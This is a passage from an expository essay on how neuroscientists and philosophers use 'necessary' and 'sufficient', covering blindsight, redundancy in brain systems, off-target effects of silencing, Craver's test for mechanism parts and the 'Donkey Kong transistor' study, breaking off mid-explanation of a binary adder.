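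Yoshihara and Yoshihara accept that switching on one gene or neuron may be enough to *trigger* an effect, but they deny that it is enough to carry the effect out. In most cases, they would replace "necessary and sufficient" with "indispensable and inducing".

Anderson and Sternberg reply that the phrase is shorthand for the results of two kinds of experiment. Geneticists call a gene necessary for a process if disabling the gene prevents the process. They call it sufficient if adding to the gene's activity makes the process happen too much, or at an unusual time or place. A gene may pass either test without passing the other. Biologists all understand that the experiment takes place in a living organism, and that a gene alone in a test tube of water would do nothing. Anderson and Sternberg consider "inducing" just another shorthand.

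Both sides are partly right, because the two experiments usually cover different ranges of cases. The removal experiment on the crayfish tested whether a stimulus that normally causes a flip could still cause one without an impulse in the lateral giants. The stimulation experiment tested whether an impulse would cause a flip without the natural stimulus. Both results are compatible with flips that involve no giant fibre, such as the slower ones. Yoshihara and Yoshihara are therefore right that "necessary and sufficient" does not have its logical meaning here, but each half of the phrase still describes a real finding.

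The phrase "necessary and sufficient" is more misleading when experimenters manipulate many cells together, as Anderson and Sternberg partly concede. Suppose that activating a population of neurons makes a mouse attack, and silencing the same population stops it from attacking. Some of the neurons might account for the first result and others for the second, and then no single neuron would be both necessary and sufficient. Anderson and Sternberg suggest writing that the neurons are necessary and also sufficient "as a population".

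Yoshihara and Yoshihara objected that a cell might be necessary for a trivial reason. An animal that has lost the neurons controlling its legs may stop fighting, but this would not make them neurons for aggression. Anderson and Sternberg compare the fuel in a car with the accelerator pedal. The car will not run without either, but pressing the pedal makes it go faster and filling the tank does not. Biologists call a factor "permissive" if it works like the fuel and "instructive" if it works like the pedal. Removal alone cannot tell them apart, so an experimenter also has to try adding more, in this case by stimulating the neurons.

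Lindsay's criticism goes further. The early work concerned simple behaviours and neurons only a synapse or two away from them. Complex behaviour requires many circumstances that are jointly sufficient, and neuroscientists almost never know them all. Two laboratories with slightly different set-ups might therefore disagree about whether the same neurons are sufficient. She would still have researchers stimulate and inactivate neurons, but use the results to model the whole process instead of labelling one part of it "sufficient".

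Replacing "necessary" with "indispensable" changes nothing, because the words are synonyms. "Inducing" makes a weaker claim than "sufficient" and is often more accurate. If stimulating a cell produces a behaviour on six trials out of ten, the cell induces the behaviour but is not sufficient for it under those conditions. Neither word specifies what C includes, and that omission leads people to apply a result from one kind of animal or situation to another. Lindsay's objection applies whichever word is used, because it concerns how little anyone knows about C. It is a reason to make narrower claims about sufficiency in complex systems, but not to stop making them.

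### Making blind people see light

Electrical stimulation of the visual cortex can make people see spots of light, called phosphenes, even if they are blind. Fernández and colleagues (2021), in *Visual percepts evoked with an intracortical 96-channel microelectrode array inserted in human occipital cortex*, implanted 96 electrodes for six months in the visual cortex of a 57-year-old woman who had been completely blind for 16 years. With a single electrode, she needed an average current of about 67 microamperes to see a spot, though this varied widely between electrodes. She needed less when several electrodes were used together. With patterns of stimulation, she could identify some letters and recognise the boundaries of objects, and she got better at recognising complex patterns with practice.

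The current was sufficient for her to see a spot, given that she was awake and the rest of her visual system worked from the cortex onwards. The conditions C may also include her four decades of earlier sight, since an experiment on one person who used to see cannot show whether the current would be sufficient in someone who had never seen. The current was not sufficient for ordinary vision. She could make out only some letters, and a spot of light carries information about the surroundings only if something, such as a camera, makes the current depend on them.

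The result also shows that a signal from the retina was not *necessary* for her experience of light, because her eyes were not supplying one. *Are There Neural Correlates of Consciousness?* (Noë and Thompson, 2004) quotes a 1983 passage in which the vision scientists Teller and Pugh predicted something similar. They reasoned that the neurons whose activity is most directly linked to a perceptual state could not be in the retina, because stimulating the right neurons in the brain would presumably produce the perception even if there were no retina.

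Stimulating one area of the visual cortex also activates the areas to which it sends signals, so the neurons crucial to the resulting experience may not be the ones next to the electrodes. Chalmers (2000), in *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?*, describes testing whether an area is the correlate of an experience by stimulating the next area along the pathway. If the person has the experience while the first area is inactive, the correlate probably lies further on.

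### Why a neural correlate need not be necessary

*A Deeper Look at the "Neural Correlate of Consciousness"* (Fink, 2016) traces the popularity of the term "neural correlate of consciousness" to a 1994 book by Francis Crick, who hoped to be able to say that you perceive red "if and only if" certain neurons behave in a certain way. That would make the neurons' behaviour both necessary and sufficient for perceiving red. Chalmers dropped the necessity requirement and asked only for a minimal system that is sufficient under conditions C.

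Chalmers's reason was that there might be two systems, M and N, either of which could produce pain when in the right state. Neither would be necessary for pain, but it would be natural to call both of them correlates. Fink gives four reasons for the same conclusion. If some particular neural activity were necessary for an experience by definition, researchers would be ruling out in advance

- conscious machines,
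- silicon implants that preserve consciousness by replacing damaged tissue,
- different groups of neurons that produce the same experience, and
- the recovery of an experience after brain damage.

They should leave such questions open until there is evidence. However, the reasons are not equally strong if necessity always holds within a stated range of cases. The claim that certain activity is necessary for pain *in healthy human brains* doesn't cover machines, implants or damaged brains. The possibility that different neurons can produce the same experience is harder to set aside, because this could happen within one healthy brain. Fink thinks some redundancy of this kind is likely, since neurons die all the time without the person noticing any change.

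Sufficiency alone is too weak a requirement. Fink observes that the total state of an opera-goer's brain is sufficient for hearing a particular note, but also for feeling the discomfort of the seat. Requiring the system to be minimal excludes whatever is irrelevant to the experience.

Conditions C keep the neural correlate of an experience from including too much. Almost nobody believes that a piece of cortex in a jar would be conscious, even if its neurons were firing exactly as they do in a person who sees a face. Chalmers therefore distinguishes the *total* correlate, which includes everything physically required for the experience, from the *core* correlate, which is what most researchers are looking for. The core correlate is sufficient for the experience only while the rest of the brain works normally.

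If C covers only everyday vision, we cannot separate the candidates, because activity at every stage from the retina onwards tends to match what a person sees. Unusual stimuli can help to separate them. Chalmers describes experiments in which Logothetis and colleagues trained monkeys to press different bars for different images, such as horizontal and vertical stripes, and then showed a different image to each eye. People shown two images this way usually see them alternately. When a monkey reported only horizontal stripes, many V1 cells that respond to vertical stripes were still firing. In the inferior temporal cortex, much further along the visual pathway, almost all the active cells matched the monkey's report. Chalmers concludes that V1 is unlikely to be the correlate of what the monkey sees, though he allows that some small part of it might be. This is compatible with the results from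 implants, because stimulating the early visual cortex could reliably start a process that ends in seeing, even if the experience corresponds to activity elsewhere.

Chalmers would also let C include limited brain stimulation, but not lesions. Damage can prevent a system from producing an experience it would normally produce, and it can change which system produces that experience. He therefore calls lesion studies "methodologically dangerous" in the search for correlates, though he accepts them as indirect evidence. By his standard, the boy who sees with little or no V1 does not refute the view that V1 is part of the correlate in an ordinary brain.

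If researchers know only that a brain state is sufficient for a capacity, they cannot infer from the state's absence that the capacity is absent. Fink gives the example of an anaesthetist who wants to be sure that a patient feels no pain. The absence of one state that is sufficient for pain does not settle the matter, because some other state might also be sufficient. Fink compares this to inferring that someone has not been fined because he did not spit in the street, when he might have been fined for jaywalking. The argument that fish feel no pain because they lack a cortex has the same weakness. Even if certain activity in the human cortex were known to be sufficient for pain, it would not follow that an animal without a cortex feels none.

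## Redundancy and recovery: when no single area is necessary

If more than one system is sufficient for a capacity, the capacity can survive the loss of any one of them. This makes removal experiments harder to interpret, because removing an area might cause no deficit even if the area normally contributes to the capacity.

Suppose that a capacity is present whenever

(A and B) or C

is working. A and B might be two relay stations on one pathway, and C a separate pathway. The table gives the result of removing each part and each pair of parts.

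| Removed | Still working | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A, B, C | Present |
| A | B, C | Present, through C |
| B | A, C | Present, through C |
| C | A, B | Present, through A and B |
| A and B | C | Present, through C |
| A and C | B | Absent |
| B and C | A | Absent |

Removing any one part makes no difference, so none of them is necessary. But each is an INUS condition, a non-redundant part of a sufficient condition, and all three may be active in the intact system. An experimenter who removed them one at a time might wrongly conclude that none of them contributed to the capacity. If C is already missing, A becomes necessary in the circumstances, as the right optic nerve did for the man who lost his left eye.

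The capacity fails only if both pathways fail, which happens when

(not A or not B) and not C.

Removing two parts is therefore informative only if they belong to different pathways, and the experimenter may not know which parts those are. The number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten parts to 4,950 for a hundred. If three independent pathways each support the capacity, removing any two parts would not abolish it. The table also doesn't show whether C always works alongside A and B or is idle until they fail. It assumes that removing one part leaves the others unchanged, which is often false of brains and can be false of artificial neural networks.

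When an animal recovers from the loss of one brain area, the redundancy that allowed the recovery may not have existed before the lesion. Bell and Bultitude (2018), in *Methods matter*, discuss the example of rapid eye movements. Stimulating either the frontal eye field, in the frontal lobe, or the superior colliculus makes a monkey's eyes jump, and both areas connect directly to the brainstem circuits that move the eyes. Monkeys that lose one of the two soon recover, but monkeys that lose both have a lasting deficit. In another experiment, researchers briefly numbed the colliculus and then stimulated the frontal eye field. If the two pathways were independent, the eyes should have moved as usual, but they moved only about half the time and landed less consistently. Bell and Bultitude infer that one structure can take over from the other, but only after a delay in which the brain reorganises.

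Removing two structures can also suggest redundancy where there is none. Mishkin found that monkeys had only mild trouble recognising objects after losing either the amygdala or the hippocampus, but serious trouble after losing both, which suggested that each could compensate for the loss of the other. But Mishkin had removed them by suction, which also damaged the cortex next to them. Later researchers damaged only that cortex and found similar memory deficits. When they destroyed the amygdala and hippocampus with a toxin that spared the neighbouring cortex and the nerve fibres passing through, the monkeys had no deficit.

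### Degeneracy

Neuroscientists call redundancy between unlike structures "degeneracy". Cathy Price and Karl Friston used it in 2002 to challenge a standard research strategy. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* (Genon, Reid and colleagues, 2018) explains that researchers had expected lesions to identify the areas necessary for a task, and scans of people performing it to identify the areas that were sufficient. Combining the two methods would give the areas that were both. This fails if two systems can each perform the task, so Price and Friston concluded that "there may be no necessary and sufficient brain area" for a function.

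Reading aloud is a common example. People can pronounce a familiar word either by applying rules that link spelling to sound or by recognising the whole word. According to *Interpreting and Utilising Intersubject Variability in Brain Function*, how much someone relies on each method depends partly on how they learned to read, and the two methods engage the brain differently. *The Misguided Veneration of Averageness in Clinical Neuroscience* describes a study in which Kherif and colleagues scanned people reading words aloud and found four groups with different patterns of brain activity, although the groups read equally well.

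Memory tasks have the same problem. Someone remembering a pair of items may store them as a single unit or as two linked items, and Genon and colleagues note that the second strategy is more likely to involve the hippocampus. So whether the hippocampus looks necessary for the task could depend on which strategy the volunteers used.

Price and Friston look for the alternative systems by combining scans with evidence from lesions. Differences between healthy people who perform equally well suggest what the alternatives might be. Patients who can still do a task after brain damage provide a better test, because other systems may take over when damage has compromised one, a point for which *A Computational Neural Model for Mapping Degenerate Neural Architectures* cites Price and Friston. In the example above, a person who had lost A could still perform the task, and a scan during the task should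 show activity in C. Researchers would then need to find people who had lost both A and C and check that they fail, because an area can be active during a task without contributing to it.

Degeneracy is a reason to expect few necessary areas for complicated tasks, but it does not show that there are none. If two systems are each sufficient, no area is both necessary *and* sufficient, but an area that both systems include might still be necessary. All of Kherif's readers activated the motor cortex, which presumably controlled their speech, and a region associated with recognising words. They differed mainly in the frontal areas they used. The full cause of reading aloud might then have the form "(A and B) or (A and C)", as in Mackie's yellow fever example.

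### Temporary and permanent disruption

Researchers often silence an area for a few hours with muscimol, a drug that inhibits neurons. This leaves the brain little time to compensate, so any behaviour that fails would seem to normally depend on the area. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, found a problem with this inference.

Researchers trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, and the rats learned to do this with precise, consistent paw movements. The researchers then injected muscimol to silence the part of the motor cortex that controls the preferred paw. All five rats became much worse at the task, and their movements lost their usual form. Yet the same laboratory had previously found that rats kept this skill after permanent motor cortex lesions far larger than the silenced region.

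The comparison came about by accident, according to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*. Bence Ölveczky, who heads the laboratory, damaged one rat's motor cortex while injecting the drug and decided to destroy the damaged part with a toxin. Ten days later the rat pressed the lever correctly, although it had not practised since the damage.

Otchy and colleagues could examine the cause more closely in zebra finches, because the circuits for birdsong are better known. An area called Nif excites another, HVC, which controls the timing of the song. When they silenced Nif with muscimol, the birds soon sang again, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds or the song of adults without an HVC. The same dose injected slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the change in song was probably not caused by the drug leaking into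 HVC. After permanent lesions of Nif, the birds did not sing for two days, and then sang almost as they had before.

To find out what happened during those two days, they destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. The lesion was nearly complete in four birds. Activity in HVC fell immediately, and some songs in the next few hours were badly degraded. By the second day the songs were back to normal, and HVC's activity during singing had largely returned to its old pattern.

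Otchy and colleagues built a computer model in which HVC was a chain of neurons, each exciting the next, with extra excitation from Nif. When they removed Nif, many neurons did not reach their firing threshold, and activity travelled slowly along the chain or stopped early. When they let each neuron gradually adjust its excitability to restore its usual firing rate, the chain worked again. The birds' songs had also slowed and broken off early after the lesion, then recovered.

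Results like these have two possible explanations. One is that the temporary experiment produced an *off-target effect*. Nif and the motor cortex do not perform any part of the skill, but suddenly silencing them disrupts the areas that do. The other is that the area did contribute to the skill, and the animal recovered after a *real loss* because other parts of the brain took over the area's work. *Light Up the Brain*, for example, attributes the limited effects of motor cortex lesions to this compensation.

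Otchy and colleagues favour the off-target reading because their animals recovered without practice. A rat that had to find a new way of pressing the lever would presumably need to try it first, though some compensation might happen without practice. The evidence is stronger for the finches, since HVC's activity returned to its earlier pattern instead of developing a new one. No comparable recording was possible for the rats because nobody had identified the circuits that perform the skill.

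Recovery alone doesn't show which reading is correct. Torok, Luebbert and colleagues (2023), in *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, permanently silenced some of the inhibitory neurons in a circuit that zebra finches need for singing. This disrupted the birds' songs for about two months, and then the songs recovered. It would be odd to conclude that those neurons had never contributed to singing.

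On both readings, losing Nif initially prevents a finch from singing properly. Nif is therefore necessary for normal song within hours of its loss, but not two days later. The readings differ on whether Nif supplies something specific to the song or only keeps HVC excitable enough to produce it.

The extent of an inactivation matters as well as its duration. Animals can often retrieve memories without the dentate gyrus, which is part of the hippocampus. Yet silencing only the 6 to 9% of its cells that were active during learning impairs retrieval, according to *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain*. Perhaps losing the whole area brings an alternative system into use, while a smaller loss leaves the animal relying on the impaired one. Such a change can be fast. When researchers silenced certain cells in another part of the hippocampus, nearby cells that had been quiet became active.

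### Blindsight in mice

The recent experiments of Bhatla and colleagues on mice combine temporary silencing, permanent damage and double lesions. Their virtual-environment task gives a mouse a way to indicate that it sees nothing on one side. On each trial the mouse chooses one of three places:

- With targets on the left and in the centre, running left brings a reward.
- With targets on the right and in the centre, running right brings a reward.
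- With a target only in the centre, running to the centre brings a reward.

The central target is an opt-out, like the "no light" panel in Cowey and Stoerig's experiment with monkeys. A mouse should choose the central target when it sees nothing at the sides. Trained mice chose correctly on more than 95% of trials. Before surgery, the mice also had occasional trials with only a left target, only a right target, or no target. These trials allowed a test for blindsight, because a mouse that ignored the right target when it could opt out might still run to that target when it appeared alone.

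Some mice run right by habit, so Bhatla and colleagues corrected for this. If *R* is the fraction of trials on which a mouse runs right when the right target is present, and *R*₀ is the fraction when that target is missing but the display is otherwise the same, then

adjusted accuracy = (*R* − *R*₀) / (1 − *R*₀).

If a mouse runs right on 20% of trials with right and central targets, and on 10% with the central target alone, its adjusted accuracy with the opt-out is (0.2 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1), or about 11%. If it runs right on 70% of trials with only the right target, and on 40% with no target, its adjusted accuracy without the opt-out is (0.7 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or 50%. Bhatla and colleagues called a mouse blind if it scored below 50% with the opt-out available, and called its behaviour "blindsight-like" if it did significantly better without the opt-out.

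After the researchers removed V1 by suction, 14 of 16 mice were blind on the opposite side by this standard, and 8 of those 14 showed blindsight-like behaviour. They compare this with a rate of about 60% in human patients, though at least one study found a much lower one. In another task, seven mice had to run to a near or a far target on the same side, with no opt-out. Six of the seven were blind in the three-choice task, and four of those six did significantly better in this one.

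Perhaps the mice could see the right target but found it less noticeable than the central one. To test this, Bhatla and colleagues made the right target very faint for mice with an intact V1. These mice also ran to the centre when both targets were present. But when the faint target appeared alone, they ran right no more often than when there was no target. After losing V1, the same mice could distinguish the right target alone, at full strength, from no target. Faintness alone therefore did not reproduce the effect of the lesion, though Bhatla and colleagues accept that it might under other conditions. They also recommend new experiments that use the same display to test both kinds of vision, since the central target was present in only one of their two measures.

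These controls make it more likely that the mice had lost something like conscious vision, but Bhatla and colleagues still call it only "putatively" conscious. The claim that running to the centre means "I see nothing there" relies on an analogy with people, who can tell us when they see nothing. A mouse with no experiences could behave the same way if it had two visual systems and relied on one only when the other detected nothing.

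### Damage to the thalamus and hippocampus

The suction operation also killed many neurons in the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the retina to V1. Bhatla and colleagues therefore destroyed V1 in other mice with a toxin that kills neurons but spares passing fibres. Most of the LGN survived, and the mice kept nearly all of their vision. The table gives the results of this and their other experiments, all on the left side of the brain.

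| Intervention | Mice | Vision on the right |
|---|---|---|
| V1 removed by suction, LGN also damaged | 16 | 14 blind, 8 of them with blindsight-like behaviour |
| V1 destroyed by toxin | 9 | Slightly impaired |
| V1 silenced for hours | 5 | Blind, without blindsight-like behaviour |
| LGN silenced for hours | 5 | Blind, without blindsight-like behaviour |
| Hippocampus destroyed by toxin | 6 | No effect |
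| Hippocampus silenced for hours | 5 | Blind, with blindsight-like behaviour |
| V1 and hippocampus destroyed by toxin | 7 | 5 blind, 2 of them with blindsight-like behaviour |

The hippocampus is an unexpected candidate for a role in seeing, because researchers associate it mainly with memory and navigation. Bhatla and colleagues propose that in an intact mouse the signals for conscious vision pass through the LGN, V1 and the hippocampus in turn. If the mouse permanently loses V1 or the hippocampus, its brain finds a way around the gap, but it cannot do so if both are gone. On this proposal, the condition for conscious vision is at first

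LGN and V1 and hippocampus,

but after recovery from a lesion it becomes

LGN and (V1 or hippocampus).

The formula itself changes. A table of removals made weeks after surgery would therefore describe the recovered brain correctly and the intact brain incorrectly.

The double-lesion results are good evidence that the hippocampus can help a mouse see after it has lost V1. Among mice with V1 lesions, those with more damage to the hippocampus had worse vision. But this does not show that an intact mouse uses the hippocampus to see. The evidence for that comes from silencing the hippocampus, which can have off-target effects, as Bhatla and colleagues acknowledge. Mice whose testing began the day after a hippocampal lesion did about as well as mice that rested for ten days, so any recovery was fast. The brain might have rerouted signals in that time, but other visual areas might equally have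 been recovering from a sudden loss of input, as HVC did in the finches.

Silencing V1 for a few hours left the mice with less vision than removing it permanently, which is another reason for caution. Bhatla and colleagues allow for two explanations. Either blindsight normally depends on V1 and the brain finds a substitute after V1 is removed, or the sudden silencing also disrupted the other areas that support blindsight.

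The experiments suggest that V1 lesions in people may destroy conscious vision partly because the LGN degenerates afterwards. In the patients whose scans Bhatla and colleagues analysed, the LGN on the damaged side was 34% smaller on average. Francis Crick rejected the idea that conscious vision depends on the hippocampus because patients with hippocampal damage do not report going blind. On the new proposal, they would have recovered before anyone asked, and temporarily silencing the hippocampus on one side should make a person unable to see consciously on the other. Trying this would be a much stronger test than any experiment on mice, because a person could report whether they could see.

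### Vision after early damage to V1

A brain that loses V1 very early has more opportunity to develop differently, as in the boy who could name objects and recognise faces despite damage to both occipital lobes. Bourne and Morrone (2017) review further evidence in *Plasticity of Visual Pathways and Function in the Developing Brain*. Macaques that lost V1 at two months old had more vision as adults than those that lost it in adulthood, and children with V1 damage from around birth saw much better than people with similar injuries from adolescence.

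Bourne and Morrone suggest that a temporary pathway explains the difference. In newborn marmosets, a strong connection bypasses V1, running from the retina to the pulvinar, another part of the thalamus, and then to the motion area V5. This connection normally shrinks in the first months of life as the route through the LGN and V1 takes over. When researchers removed V1 in the first weeks of life, the connection stayed strong into adulthood. In adults it had already shrunk, and it did not grow back after V1 was removed. In terms of the earlier example, C exists in young animals and disappears unless they lose A early enough.

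The human evidence for this pathway is less direct. Bourne and Morrone describe a child who had a large brain tumour before birth. Surgery at three months severely damaged the fibres that carry visual signals to V1 on one side. Nobody noticed a problem with the child's sight, and tests at the age of seven found only a slight loss at the far edge of the visual field. A scan showed an unusually strong connection between the thalamus and what was probably V5, but could not show whether the connection began in the pulvinar or the LGN. The scan also showed fibres continuing from V5 to the region of V1, so visual signals may still have reached V1 indirectly. Leisman, Machado and Melillo (2021), in *Cortical Visual Impairment in Childhood*, report a similar case, in which the fibres had grown around a lesion and still reached the occipital cortex. Such cases are evidence that the usual route to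 V1 is unnecessary, which is a weaker claim than that V1 itself is unnecessary.

Early damage does not always preserve conscious vision. Bourne and Morrone also describe children born with damage to the fibres leading to V1 on one side, who moved around a room almost as well as other children. They could judge the direction of motion in the affected half of the visual field, but reported seeing nothing there. Stimuli in that half produced no measurable response in the damaged hemisphere but activated V1 in the healthy one. Bourne and Morrone infer that activity in V1 is not sufficient for awareness. The children had extensive blindsight, but not the conscious vision of the boy with damage to both occipital lobes.

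A monkey called S also fits the pathway explanation poorly. *Preserved extrastriate visual network in a monkey with substantial, naturally occurring damage* reports that she had almost no V1, probably from birth. She behaved normally among her cage mates, and researchers discovered the damage only after her poor performance on visual tasks led them to scan her brain. She had trouble touching a single coloured character on a screen and never learned to release a lever in response to a visual signal. On the scan, her connections to V5 from both the LGN and the pulvinar appeared at least ten times weaker than those of other monkeys. A strengthened pathway to V5 should have been conspicuous if it had supported her remaining vision. She may have relied instead on many weak connections to several visual areas.

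The surviving pathway might also depend on the patient's age. Bourne and Morrone discuss a study of adults with V1 damage in which everyone with blindsight had an intact connection between the LGN and V5, while those without blindsight had a damaged or undetectable one. Connections from the pulvinar did not predict who had blindsight, although the pulvinar and LGN are hard to distinguish on scans.

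Early damage does not guarantee a good outcome. Bridge, Hicks and colleagues (2010), in *Visual activation of extra-striate cortex in the absence of V1 activation*, contrast two people with early damage to both sides of the brain. One seemed blind at two and a half but not visually impaired at seven. The other, injured at birth, remained severely impaired, though he could name a few colours and perceive rapid movement. The first person's damage appeared to be limited to V1, while the second's extended through much of the occipital lobes. Recovery may therefore depend as much on which areas around V1 survive as on the age at which someone loses V1.

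## Parts of a mechanism and background conditions

When a person's heart stops, they lose sight within seconds. The heart is therefore necessary for human vision, at least as clearly as V1 is, but researchers don't study the heart to find out how people see. It supplies the brain with oxygen and glucose, which all brain activity needs. Philosophers call something a *background condition* if a capacity needs it but it isn't part of the mechanism that performs the capacity.

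A part of a mechanism can also help to explain a capacity without being necessary for it, so necessity cannot be what makes something a part. Mckilliam (2024), in *A mechanistic alternative to minimal sufficiency as the guiding principle*, gives the example of a turbocharger, a compressor that runs on an engine's exhaust and feeds extra air back to the engine. Many cars run well without one, but an explanation of how a turbocharged car accelerates would be incomplete if it left the turbocharger out. Mckilliam thinks the prefrontal cortex might play a similar role in human consciousness. The same could be true of V1 in tree shrews, which can see without it but may still use it when they have it.

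### Craver's test

Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, describe the mechanism by which the roundworm *C. elegans* backs away when something touches its head. Touch-sensitive neurons turn the pressure into an electrical signal, which travels through a network to the neurons that control movement, and these make the muscles contract. The parts of the worm that contribute to this retreat are *constitutively relevant* to it, and many other parts are not. A part is always relevant to some particular activity, so every mechanism in the worm is a mechanism for something it does, rather than a mechanism of the worm as such.

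Carl Craver had proposed a test for constitutive relevance in his book *Explaining the Brain* (2007). If X is part of a system S, then X is constitutively relevant to one of S's capacities if

1. some change to what X does changes how S exercises the capacity, and
2. some change to how S exercises the capacity changes what X does.

Craver called this *mutual manipulability*. Mckilliam illustrates it with spatial memory in rats. Researchers engaged the capacity by putting rats in a familiar maze, and recorded activity in the hippocampus. When they inhibited the hippocampus, the rats had trouble finding their way. Craver took X to be irrelevant if changes have no effect in either direction. If they have an effect in only one direction, the test is inconclusive.

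Suppose the capacity is noticing and reporting a flash of light. V1 passes, because silencing it makes people miss the flash and because the flash changes its activity. The eye passes for the same reasons. The heart does not seem to pass. Stopping it would end the capacity, but it beats in much the same way whether or not the person sees a flash.

The result for the eye changes if the capacity is defined as having a visual experience, however the experience arises. An experimenter can then engage the capacity by stimulating the visual cortex, as Fernández and colleagues did in a blind woman, and this need not change anything in the retina. On this definition, the retina looks like a cause of the experience rather than a part of its mechanism. Mckilliam draws the same conclusion about pictures of faces. Changing the picture changes what a person sees, but stimulating the brain to change what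 the person sees doesn't change the picture.

It also becomes less certain whether V1 is part of the mechanism or a background condition. In Logothetis's monkeys, many V1 cells kept responding to an image that the monkey no longer reported, so their responses did not always change when the experience did. Mckilliam compares V1 to a radio's on/off switch. V1 may control whether other areas can affect visual experience, but not what the experience is of.

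The test doesn't exclude the heart as firmly as it seems to. Seeing a snake can raise a person's pulse, and Craver's wording requires only *some* change. Requiring X to be part of S doesn't exclude the heart either, because the heart is part of the person, and taking S to be "the visual system" would assume in advance what belongs in that system. *Beyond the ‘second brain’* (2026) applies the test to gut bacteria and concludes that their signals are part of some cognitive processes, particularly those involving emotion and the sensing of the body's internal state. That may be true, but a test that includes the heart because a frightening sight raises the pulse would include almost anything in the body that responds to stress.

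### Can anyone intervene on a whole?

Craver based his test on James Woodward's theory of causation. In this theory, X causes Y if an ideal intervention on X could change Y. An ideal intervention affects Y only through X. For example, a fall in air pressure lowers a barometer's reading and also brings a storm, but not through the barometer. The fall is therefore not an ideal intervention on the barometer, and the storm is not evidence that barometers cause storms.

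Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argued that nobody can perform an ideal intervention on a whole with respect to its own parts. Their example is the mimosa, a plant whose leaves fold when something touches them. Certain cells release potassium ions, which lowers the pressure inside them and makes their tissue collapse. The argument has four steps:

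1. The folding consists of what the parts do, so it cannot change unless some part changes.
2. Anything that causes the folding must therefore also cause a change in some part.
3. A whole and its parts do not cause one another, because a cause must be distinct from its effect.
4. A touch must therefore affect the part by a route that does not go through the folding.

The touch causes both the folding and the release of potassium, just as the fall in pressure caused both the barometer reading and the storm. The touch is therefore not an ideal intervention on the folding, and the same argument applies to every mechanism. If passing Craver's test were necessary for being a part, no mechanism would have any parts. Craver says he meant only that passing is sufficient, but then the test is useless because nothing ever passes it.

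Baumgartner and Gebharter proposed using the difficulty as evidence that mechanisms have parts. An intervention is "fat-handed" if it unavoidably changes several things at once. If every intervention on a whole also changes its supposed parts, the best explanation may be that the whole consists of them.

Craver and colleagues agree that ideal interventions on wholes are impossible, but they argue that scientists never needed them. They redescribe a capacity as a process that leads from an input to an output. "Engaging the capacity" then means supplying the input, such as a tap on the worm's head. The tap happens before the neuron fires and does not contain the firing, so it can cause the firing in the ordinary way. On the revised test, X is part of the mechanism if:

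- blocking X's activity while supplying the input changes or prevents the output,
- stimulating X's activity produces the output,
- X's activity changes when the input produces the output, and
- the activity is of the same kind, and within overlapping ranges, in all these experiments.

Together, these results show that X lies causally between the input and the output. The table applies the first three conditions to a person who reports a flash.

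| Part | Block it | Stimulate it | Show a flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | Person misses the flash | Person sees light | Activity changes |
| V1 | Person misses the flash | Person sees light | Activity changes |
| Heart | Person loses consciousness | Person sees no light | Heartbeat hardly changes |

The matching condition resolves the snake example. Seeing a snake might raise someone's pulse from 70 to 100, but vision fails only if the heart nearly stops, so the ranges don't overlap. In a similar example from Craver and colleagues, brushing a worm's head makes a touch neuron fire faster, and making that neuron fire extremely fast can kill it, but no amount of brushing will do so. Matching is also a problem for V1, because the activity an electrode produces is unlike the activity a real flash produces. The phosphenes are therefore weaker evidence than the table suggests.

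### What the revised test leaves undecided

Craver and colleagues say that anything that passes their test is a part, but that some parts will fail it. One example is a bicycle's bottom bracket, which holds the spindle between the pedals in place. Pedalling does nothing without the bracket, but stimulating the bracket doesn't drive the bicycle, and pedalling doesn't change the bracket. Another example is a kidney, because either of a person's two kidneys can regulate the blood's concentration on its own, so removing one may have no measurable effect.

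Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, object that a test of this kind can never show that something is *not* a part. In his book, Craver had aimed to separate parts from background conditions. For instance, he excluded the increase in blood flow that brain scanners detect during a task, because people could still do the task without it. The revised test doesn't support that exclusion. Baumgartner and Casini also object that the test turns constitutive explanation into a kind of causal explanation, since it only identifies steps between an input and an output.

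The complaint about causal explanation matters to philosophers who want parts to explain wholes in some special, non-causal way, but a neuroscientist could accept the revised test without caring about that. The inability to exclude anything matters more. The heart and the bottom bracket give the same results in these experiments. Each is needed for its process, but stimulating it doesn't produce the output and the input doesn't change it. If the bracket is a part anyway, something else must explain why the heart is not.

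One candidate is *specificity*, which Mckilliam illustrates with a radio. Cutting the mains electricity silences the radio but also stops the fridge, whereas the radio's own switch affects only the radio. Similarly, stopping the heart ends hearing and memory as well as sight, but damage to V1 mainly affects sight. This is a good reason to treat the heart as background, though specificity alone cannot distinguish parts from background conditions. Blocking a small artery that supplied only V1 would have effects as specific as damaging V1, even though the artery does not process visual signals.

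The test also cannot correct a bad measure of the capacity. Mckilliam points out that damaging a rat's motor cortex makes the rat worse at running through a maze, but the motor cortex may not be part of spatial memory, just as the neurons controlling an animal's legs are not neurons for aggression. One has to know what the artery and the motor cortex do to classify them correctly.

### The "Donkey Kong transistor"

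Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers already understand. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. An earlier team had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors, which act as switches. A nearly identical chip ran Atari's early games console, and the simulation was accurate enough to run the original games.

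Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three kinds of behaviour. They disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Result of disabling the transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still started | 1,565 |
| One game failed | 186 |
| Two games failed | 200 |
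| All three games failed | 1,560 |

If removing a transistor stops only Donkey Kong from running, then by the usual reasoning it is necessary for that game alone, and one might call it a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording consider this "grossly misleading", because no transistor is specialised for a game. Transistors make up logic gates, and gates make up circuits for simple operations, such as addition, that all sorts of programs use.

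A simple adder shows how such a circuit could *look* specialised. It takes two binary digits and has two outputs:

- the *sum* is 1 if exactly one of the digits is 1, and otherwise 0;
- the *carry* is 1 if both digits are 1, and otherwise 0.

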